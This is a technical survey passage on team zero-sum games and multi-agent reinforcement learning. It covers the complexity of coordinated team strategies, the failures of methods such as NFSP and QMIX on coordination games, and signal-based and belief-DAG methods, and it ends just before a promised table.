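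The random tests are therefore a fair guide to games in which the team does reasonably well whatever its members play. The worst cases are a better guide when the opponent can choose where to attack and the team loses everything if its members' moves don't match. For games between these extremes, the only reliable way to know how much the team loses when moves are hidden is to compute it, which can be hard.

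### The cost of finding the best strategy

If teammates can communicate throughout the game, a computer can find their best strategy in polynomial time. Celli and Gatti rebuild the game tree so that every member knows what the others know and have done, which takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of nodes. The team then has perfect recall, so linear programming can solve the game.

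With only a shared signal, the problem is NP-hard. The proof uses the same kind of clause puzzle as Čermák and colleagues' proof for independent strategies, but builds a different game from it. The opponent picks a clause, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_3$ is false". Ann sees the clause and names one of its variables. Bob sees the variable but not the clause, and says whether the variable is true or false. The team earns 1 if his answer makes the clause true.

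Bob's plan in effect assigns true or false to every variable. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the team can guarantee 1. Otherwise, each joint plan fails on at least one clause, and an opponent who picks clauses at random keeps the team's expected payoff below 1. Finding the team's value therefore determines whether a satisfying assignment exists. Bob sees Ann's only move, so the difficulty comes entirely from the clause that she knows and he doesn't. If he also saw the clause, the team could always win. The problem is just as hard when chance picks the clause and the team has no opponent.

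Even when the team knows how the opponent will play, an approximately best reply can be hard to find. Celli and Gatti show that in trees of depth $3h$, no efficient method can guarantee more than $(7/8)^h$ of the best payoff unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve). For a tree of depth 30, that is about 26 per cent.

Finding the best independent strategies is at least as difficult, and it is NP-hard even when all players move once, at the same time. Given an hour per game, Celli and Gatti's programs solved trees with more than 16,000 final outcomes under full communication and more than 2,000 with a signal. Without a signal, the running time grew quickly and varied widely from game to game.

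Carminati and colleagues classify these problems more precisely, for games in which players always know how many moves have taken place. They ask whether a team can guarantee at least a given payoff, allowing for a tiny error. Against a single opponent, this question is NP-complete both for lotteries over joint plans (mixed strategies) and for independent strategies (behavioural strategies). Anyone given a good strategy can check it quickly by working backwards through the tree to find the opponent's best reply, but a fast way to find one would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. The lottery is short enough to write down because the team never needs more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of actions.

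If the opponent is also a team, even checking a strategy is hard, because finding the other team's best reply is NP-hard. With lotteries over joint plans, the problem is $\Delta_2^P$-complete, so a computer could solve it efficiently if it could get instant answers to NP problems. With independent strategies, it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. This class includes questions about whether one side has a choice that works against every choice by the other, and nobody knows how to answer them all efficiently, even with instant answers to NP problems.

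A team might settle for any Nash equilibrium instead of the best one. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding one against a single opponent is complete for CLS, a class of problems that one can solve by improving a solution in small steps until no small step helps. The paper also gives an algorithm that efficiently finds approximate equilibria if they don't have to be very precise.

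Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that with at least two players on each side, the problem becomes as hard as finding an equilibrium in games of any kind, even for moderate precision. They think this explains an earlier finding that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games. An arbitrary equilibrium is also a poor substitute for the best one, since the coordination game has equilibria in which the team earns nothing.

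### How unequal the teammates' information is

Many real games are easier than the worst case because teammates know nearly the same things. Carminati and colleagues measure how much teammates' knowledge differs with a number $k$, the game's information complexity. To compute it, one groups the nodes that the team as a whole cannot reliably tell apart, including nodes that a teammate will confuse later. For each node, one lists every member's most recent information set, leaving out a set if a teammate's later set already implies both that set and the action taken there. The largest number of different sets listed within one group is $k$.

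If $k=1$, all teammates have the same information and the team coordinator has perfect recall. In the coordination game, $k=1$ when Bob sees Ann's move, because his information set then shows what she did. If he doesn't see it, the list contains both Ann's set and his own, so $k=2$. If the team has a signal, inflation brings $k$ back to 1. In poker, $k$ is at most the number of teammates times the number of hands each could hold. For two teammates, this bound is 24 in twelve-card Kuhn poker and 2,652 in Texas hold'em, where a player's two private cards can form 1,326 hands.

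Their algorithm for teams with a signal works on a graph of the team's possible decisions. If the tree has $|H|$ nodes and no decision has more than $b$ actions, the graph has at most

$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

links. The main factor, $(b+1)^k$, counts the ways a joint plan can treat the $k$ information sets in a group. The plan either never reaches a set or picks one of its $b$ actions. For $k=1$ the bound is polynomial, and each increase of 1 in $k$ multiplies it by $b+1$.

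Some exponential growth in $k$ is unavoidable under standard assumptions about hard problems, even for a team with no opponent. In general, the bound must also depend on the number of actions, but not if the coordinator always remembers the team's own actions, as it does when teammates see all of each other's moves. Each choice can then be split into a series of yes-or-no choices without raising $k$, and the exponential factor becomes about $3^k$, whatever the number of actions. With thirteen actions and $k=10$, the factor falls from $14^{10}$, about 290 billion, to 59,049. Seeing moves can therefore make a team's strategy much easier to compute, even when the teammates hold different cards.

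Carminati and colleagues compared their algorithm with an older one that builds the lottery one joint plan at a time. In the games below, two teammates play an opponent who acts last, and the running times include setting up the problem. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and make increasingly high claims about all the dice on the table.

| Game | Nodes in the tree | $k$ | Links in the team's graph | New algorithm | Older algorithm |
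|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 5 bets | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4,183,685 | 43 seconds | Over 6 hours |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 13,749,608 | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 15,564,765 | 1.6 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 1.4 seconds |

The new algorithm solves the Leduc game but runs out of memory on twelve-card Kuhn poker, even though the Leduc tree has about 39 times as many nodes. The older algorithm solves twelve-card Kuhn poker but not the Leduc game, because its difficulty depends on the number of joint plans, which grows with the number of information sets. The two teammates have 96 information sets between them in twelve-card Kuhn poker and 99,168 in the Leduc game.

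## How standard deep learning methods fail on coordination games

The algorithms described so far need the whole game tree. When the tree is too large to store, or nobody knows the game exactly, researchers can instead train neural networks through repeated play. Celli and colleagues in 2019 and Cacciamani and colleagues in 2021 tried several standard methods of training networks this way on coordination games. All of them fell short of what a team with a shared signal can guarantee, partly because the networks could not represent some strategies and partly because training missed good strategies that they could represent.

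### What the methods do

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) builds on fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player repeatedly picks the best reply to the others' average past behaviour. NFSP gives each player two networks. One estimates the payoff of each action from recorded games, which gives an approximate best reply. The other learns to imitate the player's own past best replies, so it approximates their average, which is the player's final strategy.

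Averaging each teammate's moves separately removes any correlation between them. Ann's network learns only from Ann's moves and Bob's only from Bob's, so each learns how often to go left but not when the other goes left. The two players therefore randomise independently.

Soft actor-critic trains an actor network to choose actions, using a critic network that estimates how good those actions are. The actor maximises its payoff plus a bonus $\alpha\mathcal H$, where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of its choice, so its choices stay somewhat random unless the payoff favours particular actions. In the team version that Celli and colleagues tested, each teammate has a separate actor and both share one critic. During training, the critic receives both teammates' private information, such as both defenders' hands in bridge.

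QMIX works with values instead of probabilities. Each agent learns a value $Q_i$ for each of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these into a value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for the joint action. As *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) explains in applying the method to teams of language models, the mixing network must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

for every agent. Raising one agent's value then never lowers the joint value, so the team finds the best joint action, according to $Q_{\text{tot}}$, when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. The team needs the mixing network only during training.

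The last method, SIC-MADDPG, also uses actors and critics, and its critics receive the game state and all agents' actions during training. Unlike the others, it gives teammates a shared signal and adds a training term that rewards them for making their behaviour depend on it.

Without a signal, all of these methods produce joint policies of the form

$$\pi(a_1,a_2\mid o_1,o_2)=\pi_1(a_1\mid o_1)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid o_2),$$

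where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are what the two teammates have observed. These are independent strategies. In the coordination game with hidden moves, neither teammate observes anything that varies, so the formula reduces to two fixed probabilities, $p$ for Ann and $q$ for Bob. A critic with full information can teach Bob's network that mismatches lose, but the network can respond only by changing $q$. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) makes the same point about such methods in general: a central value function guides the learning, and the agents still execute independent policies.

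Memory doesn't help here either. Cacciamani and colleagues note that QMIX agents can use recurrent networks, which summarize everything an agent has observed and done. But Bob's observations and actions before his move are the same whether Ann went left or right, so remembering them perfectly leaves him with the same $q$.

### The 2019 tests

Celli and colleagues trained NFSP and soft actor-critic on the equal coordination game with $K=100$ and measured the team's worst-case payoff. As derived earlier, a team can guarantee 50 with a signal but at most 25 with independent strategies.

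In this run, the NFSP teammates pooled their payoffs and split them equally. The team settled close to 25, which is about the best a method that produces independent strategies can do.

Nothing guarantees this result, though. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games without an opponent where teammates share a payoff, but a team game with an opponent is neither. Suppose that so far Ann and Bob have each gone left 90 per cent of the time and the opponent 20 per cent. Based on these averages, Ann expects $100\times0.9\times0.2=18$ from going left and $100\times0.1\times0.8=8$ from going right, so she goes left, and so does Bob. The opponent expects to lose 81 by going left and 1 by going right, so it goes right. Each further round strengthens this pattern, and the players approach one of the equilibria, noted earlier, in which the team earns nothing.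 Ann's two expected payoffs also get closer together over time, so in a neural version, errors and exploratory moves may be enough to break the pattern.

Soft actor-critic did worse. Ann and Bob alternated between periods of both going left and periods of both going right. An opponent who notices which side they are on can take the other, so the team's worst-case payoff in either period is 0.

The entropy bonus should discourage such predictable play, but it has to be large. Suppose Bob goes left with probability 0.6 and the opponent tosses a fair coin. Ann then earns 30 on average by going left and 20 by going right, and her best probability of going left, with the bonus included, is

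$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10/\alpha}}.$$

Ann's probability of going left is above 0.9999 at $\alpha=1$ and falls to Bob's 0.6 only at about $\alpha=25$. If $\alpha$ is much smaller than this, Ann favors left more than Bob does, which gives Bob reason to favor it more than Ann, and both end up going to the same side. Once the opponent has left the other side, occasional attempts there start to earn more reward, and the team moves back.

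Over a cycle, the teammates match each other nearly all the time and use both sides, much as a team with a signal would. But they change sides slowly, while the opponent observes and learns, whereas a signal would let them change sides from one game to the next without warning.

### The 2021 tests

The standard methods NFSP, QMIX and SIC-MADDPG all did poorly when Cacciamani and colleagues compared them with their own signal-based method. They used the unequal version of the game, where matching on one side earns 100 and on the other 50, and tested one variant where each teammate moves once and another where each moves twice. They averaged each method over ten runs and tracked the team's average reward, its exploitability (how much the players could gain by deviating) and the distance between the team's joint strategy and the optimal one.

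NFSP fails for a clear reason, at least in the short variant. The best independent strategies guarantee 17.2 there, compared with 33.3 with a signal, and teammates who play them choose different sides in 49 per cent of games. QMIX is even more limited. A QMIX agent that always takes its highest-valued action doesn't randomise, and any fixed pair of moves has a worst-case payoff of 0. Even when Cacciamani and colleagues let teammates see each other's moves in training, QMIX remained unstable and easier to exploit than NFSP. In that version Ann has to randomise and Bob has to copy her, and QMIX has no good way of learning to randomise.

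Cacciamani and colleagues attribute all three failures to decentralised strategies, which they say are too limited to describe coordinated play. This doesn't explain SIC-MADDPG's failure, because its actors receive a shared signal. Two equally likely signals are enough to guarantee 25 in the short variant, so if SIC-MADDPG fell short of that, the problem was its training. The researchers also saw policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, struggle on these games, and they suspect that rewards are too rare to learn from. Random play earns a reward in one in four games of the short variant, so this explanation seems more convincing for longer games.

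The other test was a patrolling game on a grid. Two defenders start in the centre and move one cell or stay put each round. After three rounds the opponent, who hasn't seen where they went, attacks one of four sites. The team earns 1 if both defenders are on the attacked cell and loses 1 otherwise. Defenders who secretly agree on a random site succeed one time in four, for an expected payoff of $-1/2$. If they pick sites independently, they succeed one time in sixteen at best and average $-7/8$. The signal-based method reached the optimal reward and NFSP did not.

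This may or may not be the same failure as in the coordination game. It depends on what the defenders can see, which Cacciamani and colleagues don't state. Their training procedure treats a teammate's actions as extra information and removes that information before play, which suggests that the defenders cannot see each other. If they could, a signal might be unnecessary. Suppose the sites were two moves from the centre. One defender could walk to a random site while the other waited one round and then followed a step behind, and both would arrive in time. NFSP's strategies could express that plan, so its low reward would then show only that it had failed to learn the plan.

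### Poker with visible bets

Celli and colleagues got different results in three-player Leduc poker, where all bets are public. They used three ranks in two suits, with bets of 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second. Policies that took the betting history as input usually reached some coordination, but a shared signal still improved the team's results.

This experiment is the main learning evidence behind the 2019 claim, but it is thin because it covers only one game, comes from a working paper, and has no run with the bets hidden. The researchers compare Leduc poker with the coordination game, but the two differ in much more than the visibility of moves. In the coordination game, the team loses the whole payoff if its players mismatch. In poker, a teammate who ignores the partner's bets can still win money with good cards, so a respectable payoff is weak evidence that the teammates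 are reacting to each other. A cleaner test would be to train the same networks on the same poker game twice, once with the partner's bets in each player's input and once without them, and compare the payoffs.

The finding that a signal still helps is better supported, because it agrees with the values that Farina and colleagues computed for three-rank Leduc poker.

The 2021 tests come closer to a controlled comparison. NFSP produced well-matched play when trained on the coordination game with teammates' moves visible, but not when trained on the same game with those moves hidden. This supports the idea that seeing a teammate's move makes coordination learnable, but it doesn't show that the same is true in poker, where the opponent sees the move too.

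### Failures of representation and failures of learning

These results mix two kinds of loss. If $v$ is the worst-case payoff of the strategy a team has learned, then

$$v_{\text{TMECor}}-v=(v_{\text{TMECor}}-v_{\text{TME}})+(v_{\text{TME}}-v).$$

The first bracket is the loss from representation, which occurs because no independent strategy is good enough, so longer training or a better critic cannot reduce it. The second is the loss from learning, which occurs when a better independent strategy exists but training has not reached it. In the equal coordination game, NFSP lost about 25 to representation and almost nothing to learning. Soft actor-critic lost 25 to each at either end of its cycle.

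In implicit coordination, letting only Bob see Ann's move removes the loss caused by limits on the policies the team can represent, but the team must still learn to use what Bob sees.

In games without an opponent, the best joint plan needs no randomness. Independent strategies can therefore always carry it out, so the first bracket is zero and only the learning problem remains. Learners still fail on these games, often because several joint actions are equally good.

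### Several equally good joint actions

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu et al., 2022) studies the smallest such game, the XOR game. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and get a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The game has two optimal joint actions, (1, 2) and (2, 1).

Agents in this field often share one network, which saves parameters and lets them learn from each other's experience. In the XOR game, the agents also have identical observations, so sharing a network forces them to choose action 1 with the same probability $\alpha$. Their average reward is then $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 1/2. This is technically also a failure of representation, but an avoidable one, because separate networks, or a shared network that also receives the agent's number as input, can express an optimal plan.

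QMIX has trouble even with separate networks. Fu and colleagues prove that no method can represent this game's payoffs if it requires the best joint action to consist of each agent's own best action, as QMIX does. If Ann's values favour action 1, such a method cannot treat any joint action in which she plays 2 as optimal, although one of them is. If neither agent's values favour either action, it must treat all four joint actions as equally good, although they are not. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, QMIX and two other such methods never matched the payoffs exactly.

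This proof alone doesn't show that QMIX plays badly, because a team can play well without valuing every joint action correctly. QMIX's best fit to the payoffs shows where it can go wrong. Suppose the agents try all four pairs of actions equally often.

| Ann's values favour | Bob's values favour | Best fit for the pairs (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) | Pair the team plays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
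| 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1/3 | (1,2) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 | (1,1) | 0 |

The true payoffs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both fits have the same total squared error, 2/3, so the training loss on these data does not favour the fit that works.

Separate policies trained by policy gradient do solve the game. If Ann plays action 1 with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, the team earns $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, and raising $p$ changes this at the rate $1-2q$. As soon as Bob leans slightly towards action 2, Ann gains by leaning towards 1, which gives Bob a stronger reason to lean towards 2. This continues until they always choose different actions. Which of them ends up with action 1 depends on how the networks were initialized. The same feedback hurt the soft actor-critic team because its opponent could exploit predictable play, but this game has no opponent.

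Fu and colleagues then tested a version that takes place over time, a grid-world game called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and need to swap places, so one must step aside for the other. Both receive a penalty at every step for their distance from the goal. The researchers ran each method three times.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| QPLEX (a more flexible relative of QMIX) | −1.48 |
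| QMIX | −1.18 |
| Policy gradient, one shared network | −0.64 |
| Policy gradient, shared network plus agent number | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 |
| Best possible | −0.48 |

Separate networks also have a drawback, since each one learns from less data. On one large map of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles between small armies, teams with separate networks won 13 per cent of games, while teams with a shared network won over 90 per cent, whether or not the network received the agent's number as an input. On another map, five marines against six, adding this input raised a shared network's win rate from 35 to 89 per cent.

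Shared networks remain the default, and their weakness persists. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested current versions of these methods on the XOR game and on an extension where three agents must choose three different actions. They scored each trained policy both with every agent taking its most probable action and with the agents sampling actions from the policy.

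| Method | Two agents, most probable action | Two agents, drawn at random | Three agents, most probable action | Three agents, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, IPPO, QMIX and MASAC | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores in the first row are what chance gives. Two agents tossing fair coins differ half the time, and three agents choosing uniformly among three actions all differ in 6 of 27 cases. MASAC is a multi-agent soft actor-critic. MAPPO and IPPO use the same learning rule, except that MAPPO has a central critic. They score the same, so the central critic made no difference in a game where the agents' observations are identical.

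The result changes when the agents' surroundings make them different. In a task where agents collect food that reappears at random places, Patil and colleagues found that a network with no built-in source of asymmetry did about as well as one that had it. Each agent is in a different position and sees different food nearby, which is enough to give them different jobs. Observed histories can do the same if they differ between agents.

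### Settling for a worse joint action

Choosing among equally good joint actions is harder when a mismatch is penalized. In the penalty game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998, two agents each have three actions. They receive 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, 2 if both choose the second, and a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. All other pairs give 0. Garrido-Merchán points out that agents who each pick their part of some optimal joint action can do arbitrarily badly, because the penalty can be arbitrarily large. They need a rule for breaking ties or a shared random seed.

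The penalty also pushes learners away from both of the best joint actions. With a penalty of 100 and a partner who still chooses at random, the first and third actions each lose 30 on average, while the second earns 2/3. Both agents therefore learn to choose the second, and because neither gains by switching alone, the team keeps earning 2 instead of 10. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, where an agent judges an action by how well it does with an untrained partner rather than with one who plays the right reply.

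Value-based methods are still prone to this failure. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) tested QMIX and QPLEX on a game of this type with three actions per agent. QMIX settled on one of the worse joint actions, while QPLEX found the best one but overestimated its value.

Fictitious play has the same weakness. Two players who start the penalty game with uniform beliefs about each other both choose the second action, and each round makes them more confident that the other will choose it again. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024) note in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* that fictitious play can miss the best team outcome even without an opponent. In their variant, agents respond to the actions they observed their teammates take in the last round instead of their teammates' average behaviour, and sometimes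 repeat their own last action. These changes bring the team close to the best outcome in the long run.

### Conditioning on a teammate's current action

The Multi-Agent Transformer, which solved the XOR game in the 2026 tests, has its agents choose in sequence. Each agent's policy takes as input the actions that earlier agents have just chosen for the same step. For two agents the joint policy is

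$$\pi(a_1,a_2)=\pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid a_1),$$

the same factorisation that let Bob copy Ann's visible move. Such a policy is called auto-regressive, and it can represent any joint distribution over actions.

Fu and colleagues tested auto-regressive policies on the permutation game, which extends the XOR game to $n$ agents with $n$ actions each and rewards the team only if all agents choose different actions. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed. Independent policies that always succeed must always play the same one of the 24. An auto-regressive team can play all 24, because the first agent picks any action, the second picks any of the remaining three, and so on. Auto-regressive teams learned to cover all 24, while teams with independent policies always converged to one.

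Covering all 24 earns no more than sticking to one of them, since the game has no opponent, but the variety could help when the agents later have to adapt to a new partner. Varying their actions together is more useful against an opponent. In the coordination game, it would let an auto-regressive team secure a payoff of 50.

An auto-regressive policy changes the game, however, because each agent's action must reach the next agent before that agent chooses, without the opponent seeing it. When teammates can't see each other's moves, this amounts to a private channel during play, which the bridge defenders don't have. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the agents can communicate their actions, and that it learns more slowly than independent policies, particularly with many agents.

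Auto-regressive policies sometimes find strategies that independent ones miss. In a StarCraft battle with two marines and one stronger enemy, marines with auto-regressive policies learned to stand still and take turns firing. The enemy always turned towards whichever marine had just fired and ran back and forth between them until it died. Marines with independent policies kept moving to stay out of reach.

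Seeing a teammate's current action removes the limit on representation but doesn't solve the learning problem. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which Ann chooses A or B, and Bob sees her choice before making his own.

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 1 | 0 |
| Ann chooses B | −100 | 100 |

The best plan is for Ann to choose B and Bob to follow. But if Ann tries B early in training and Bob happens to answer A, the loss of 100 makes both of those choices less likely. Bob is right to avoid answering B with A, but he gets few chances to do so because Ann now chooses B less often. Meanwhile, the small rewards she earns from A make her more likely to choose it. The two can end up with a payoff of 1. Zhao and colleagues present this as an argument, not a measured training run. They add that existing theory guarantees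 only that sequential methods reach some Nash equilibrium, and both players choosing A is one.

A method that can represent the solution can also fail to learn it when there are too many agents. Patil and colleagues' method, in which agents share random numbers to decide who yields to whom, solves the permutation game with two and three agents. It fails to learn the game with five, even when the researchers add intermediate rewards. Five agents choosing at random all pick different actions in only 3.8 per cent of attempts, so there are few successes to learn from during training.

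Coordination also depends on which agents see which teammates' actions. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game with three agents in a line, where each neighbouring pair earns a payoff from its two actions. The team does best if all three choose 0, but if all three choose 1, no agent gains by switching alone. If the second agent sees and copies the first agent's action, and the third sees and copies the second's, the first agent does gain by switching to 0, because the other two follow and the team reaches the best outcome.

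Suppose instead that only the middle agent sees the others, and that it chooses 1 if they both do and 0 otherwise. If the first agent switches to 0, the middle agent follows, but the third agent can't see the change and stays at 1. The team does no better, so the first agent has no reason to switch, and all three remain at 1.

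## Methods that supply the missing coordination

Standard learning methods fall short on coordination games mainly because they train teammates who randomise separately. Researchers have fixed this by feeding a shared signal to learned policies, planning from what all teammates know, or building up a set of joint strategies one at a time. All three approaches need a shared random draw that the opponent doesn't see. Zhang, An and Černý (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*.

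Bob cannot learn from the draw which card Ann holds, because the team makes the draw before the deal. He can learn it only from her moves, and the methods differ in how well they find ways to convey such information through moves.

### Signals for learned policies

Celli and colleagues built Soft Team Actor-Critic (STAC) by adding a signal to the team version of soft actor-critic. Before each practice game, an imaginary player with no stake in the result picks one of a fixed number of equally likely signals. Both teammates see it, and it stays the same until the game ends. The team's joint policy is then a mixture over the signals $\xi$:

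$$\pi(a_1,a_2\mid o_1,o_2)=\sum_{\xi}x(\xi)\,\pi_1(a_1\mid o_1,\xi)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid o_2,\xi),$$

where $x(\xi)$ is the probability of signal $\xi$. Given any one signal, Ann and Bob still randomise alone, but their choices can vary together from one signal to the next. The signal has to stay fixed during a game because a joint plan may cover many moves. If Ann followed one signal early on and Bob another one later, they would combine halves of two different plans.

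The signals have no meaning at the start of training. If Ann's network learned to go left on a signal and Bob's learned to go right on it, they would mismatch whenever it appeared. STAC guards against this with hypernetworks, which take the signal as input and output the weights of the policy network for that game. Ann and Bob share the same hypernetworks, and Celli and colleagues found this essential for getting both to attach the same meaning to a signal. The critic's weights also depend on the signal, but the researchers kept the critic's encoding of it fixed because learning the encoding made the results worse and sometimes kept training from converging.

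In the equal coordination game, a team with two signals achieved a worst-case payoff close to 50. In the unequal game, a team with three signals learned the optimal two-to-one split derived earlier.

Without signals, the same learning rule cycled between the two sides. STAC doesn't force two signals to lead to different sides, but the opponent's replies push the team that way. If both signals lead left, the opponent goes right and the team earns nothing until learning moves at least one of the signals. Once the signals lead to different sides, the opponent can no longer exploit the team.

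STAC needs only practice games in which the teammates train together, not a game tree. It isn't guaranteed to converge, and Celli and colleagues tested it only on small games. Each player's policy takes that player's own view of the game as input, so in poker Bob's policy can react to Ann's bets, but the two have to learn during training what those bets should mean.

### Practising with moves in view

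Signal Mediated Strategies (SIMS), by Cacciamani and colleagues, has two stages. The first is the practice described earlier, in which the teammate's move is visible during play but deleted from the stored observations. Each record then contains an observation $o$ and the team's pair of moves $t=(t_1,t_2)$. In the second stage, separate networks for Ann and Bob learn to reproduce the records using a shared signal.

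Suppose there are $n$ signals and signal $k$ has probability $\mu_k$. The team then produces the recorded pair of moves with probability

$$P(t\mid o)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mu_k\,\pi_1(t_1\mid o,k)\,\pi_2(t_2\mid o,k),$$

and training minimises the average over the records of

$$-\log P(t\mid o)+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mu_k\big[H(\pi_1(\cdot\mid o,k))+H(\pi_2(\cdot\mid o,k))\big].$$

The first term is small when the policies, averaged over the signals, assign high probability to the recorded moves. The second term penalises private randomising, since $H$ is the entropy of a player's choice given the signal. Training adjusts both the policies and the probabilities $\mu_k$.

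The equal coordination game shows why the signal lowers the loss. Without a signal, the best Ann and Bob can do is produce each recorded pair with probability 1/4, and the first term is $\log 4\approx1.39$. With two signals, they can produce each pair with probability 1/2, and the term falls to $\log 2\approx0.69$.

This works only if the sum over signals is inside the logarithm. If the loss averaged a separate logarithm for each signal, it would fit the policies for every signal to the same records, and under each signal the players would end up randomizing independently.

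In the unequal game, both players are on the side worth 50 in two thirds of the ideal records. The first term is smallest when the signals that lead to that side have a total probability of 2/3.

Cacciamani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 for the first half of training and then raised it steadily to 1, which made training considerably more stable. In the coordination game, the penalty doesn't change the best solution, because any private randomising would produce mismatches that are absent from the records. It could do harm in other games, such as the unequal game, where a team with only one fair coin does best by adding some private randomness.

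The team had five signals in the coordination games. SIMS came close to the optimal reward whether each teammate moved once or twice, and its exploitability fell towards zero. But it depended on good practice games, and did worse when they came from QMIX instead of neural fictitious self-play.

In the patrolling game, the team had four signals, one for each site. Maps of the defenders' movements showed both going to the same site on a given signal. Cacciamani and colleagues write that two signals are enough for an optimal strategy in all their games. But two cannot be enough for the patrol if the defenders don't see each other, since they would need a separate signal for every site they cover.

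In games where the team coordinator forgets only its own moves, the earlier theorem justifies this kind of practice, and SIMS removes the need to see a teammate's move.

SIMS can fail in games with private cards, because teammates also share those cards during training. In the earlier game, Ann's move can tell Bob which of ten cards she holds. If Bob sees the card during training, he names it correctly whatever Ann does, so she has no reason to signal it. Once the program deletes the card from Bob's records, his answers look unrelated to her moves, and imitating them wins one time in ten. Cacciamani and colleagues expect training with shared information to help in card games as well, but they tested SIMS only on games without private cards.

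### Planning from what all teammates know

A team can also work out in advance what each bet will reveal. Carminati and colleagues do this in poker with a coordinator who sees every bet but none of the private cards. They trace the scheme to work by Nayyar and colleagues on decentralised control, where the team had no opponent.

On a teammate's turn, the coordinator issues a **prescription**, which assigns one action to each private hand the teammate might hold. The coordinator's **belief** is the set of situations still possible given the public moves and its earlier prescriptions. When it sees the teammate's action, it rules out every hand for which it had prescribed a different one.

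Four-card Kuhn poker is small enough to follow by hand. The cards are numbered 1 to 4, Ann acts first, Bob second and the opponent third. At the start, Ann and Bob could hold any of 12 pairs of cards.

1. The coordinator tells Ann to bet with the 4 and check with anything else, which is one of $2^4=16$ possible prescriptions. Ann checks, so she doesn't hold the 4, and 9 pairs remain.
2. The coordinator tells Bob to bet with the 4 or the 1 and check with the 2 or the 3. Bob bets, and 5 pairs remain. He holds the 4 with Ann on 1, 2 or 3, or he holds the 1 with Ann on 2 or 3.
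3. The opponent calls. The coordinator now needs an instruction for Ann with each of the cards 1, 2 and 3.

If Ann has the 1, Bob must have the 4, so the team wins whatever she does. If she has the 2, she should fold, because Bob has either the 4 or the 1. With the 4 he wins without her, and with the 1 the opponent must have the 3 or the 4, so calling would only lose another chip.

When Ann holds the 3, her call matters only if Bob bluffed with the 1, which leaves the opponent with the 2 or the 4. Against the 2, calling turns a team loss of 3 chips into a gain of 2. Against the 4, it raises the loss from 3 chips to 4. Ann should therefore call if the opponent always calls Bob's bet with the 4 and calls it with the 2 more than a fifth of the time.

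Ann and Bob can each simulate the coordinator, so it doesn't have to exist. Before play, they agree on what it would prescribe after every sequence of bets. If it randomises between prescriptions, they use the shared signal to make all its draws in advance. During the hand, each watches the bets, updates the belief and applies the current prescription to their own card. The opponent also sees the bets, but doesn't know which prescriptions the team drew.

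The scheme still works if teammates can't see each other's moves, because the coordinator remembers its own instructions. However, it can rule out fewer situations when a move is hidden.

### From beliefs to a solvable game

Carminati and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm by replacing the team with its coordinator. The result is the perfect-recall game mentioned earlier, which they call the **belief game**. Its moves are prescriptions. They prove that each joint plan in the original game corresponds to exactly one plan in the belief game and earns the same payoff against every reply. If the opponent is also a team, a second coordinator plays for it.

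Standard poker algorithms can then solve the game. Carminati and colleagues use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which both sides play repeatedly. At every decision point, each side keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and chooses actions with higher totals more often. The two sides' average strategies approach an equilibrium. The error after $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, so playing a hundred times as many rounds makes the error bound ten times smaller.

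The drawback of the belief game is its size, which for eight-card Kuhn poker is about 618 million nodes, compared with 8,401 in the original game. Much of the belief game is repeated. For example, Ann might check with 1, 2 or 3, or only with 2 or 3, and in both cases later call only with the 3. Once she has checked and called, the coordinator is certain that she holds the 3. The rest of the hand is then the same in both cases, but the belief game stores a separate copy for each.

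The **team belief DAG** has one decision point for each belief, however the coordinator reached that belief. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that several branches can lead into the same node.) The algorithm builds this graph directly from the original game without writing out the belief game. CFR on the graph produces exactly the same sequence of strategies as CFR on the belief game, with less work per round.

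The table shows the effect for some games in which the opponent acts last and for one game between two teams. As in the earlier comparison, the times include setup. The older algorithm handles only two teammates against one opponent.

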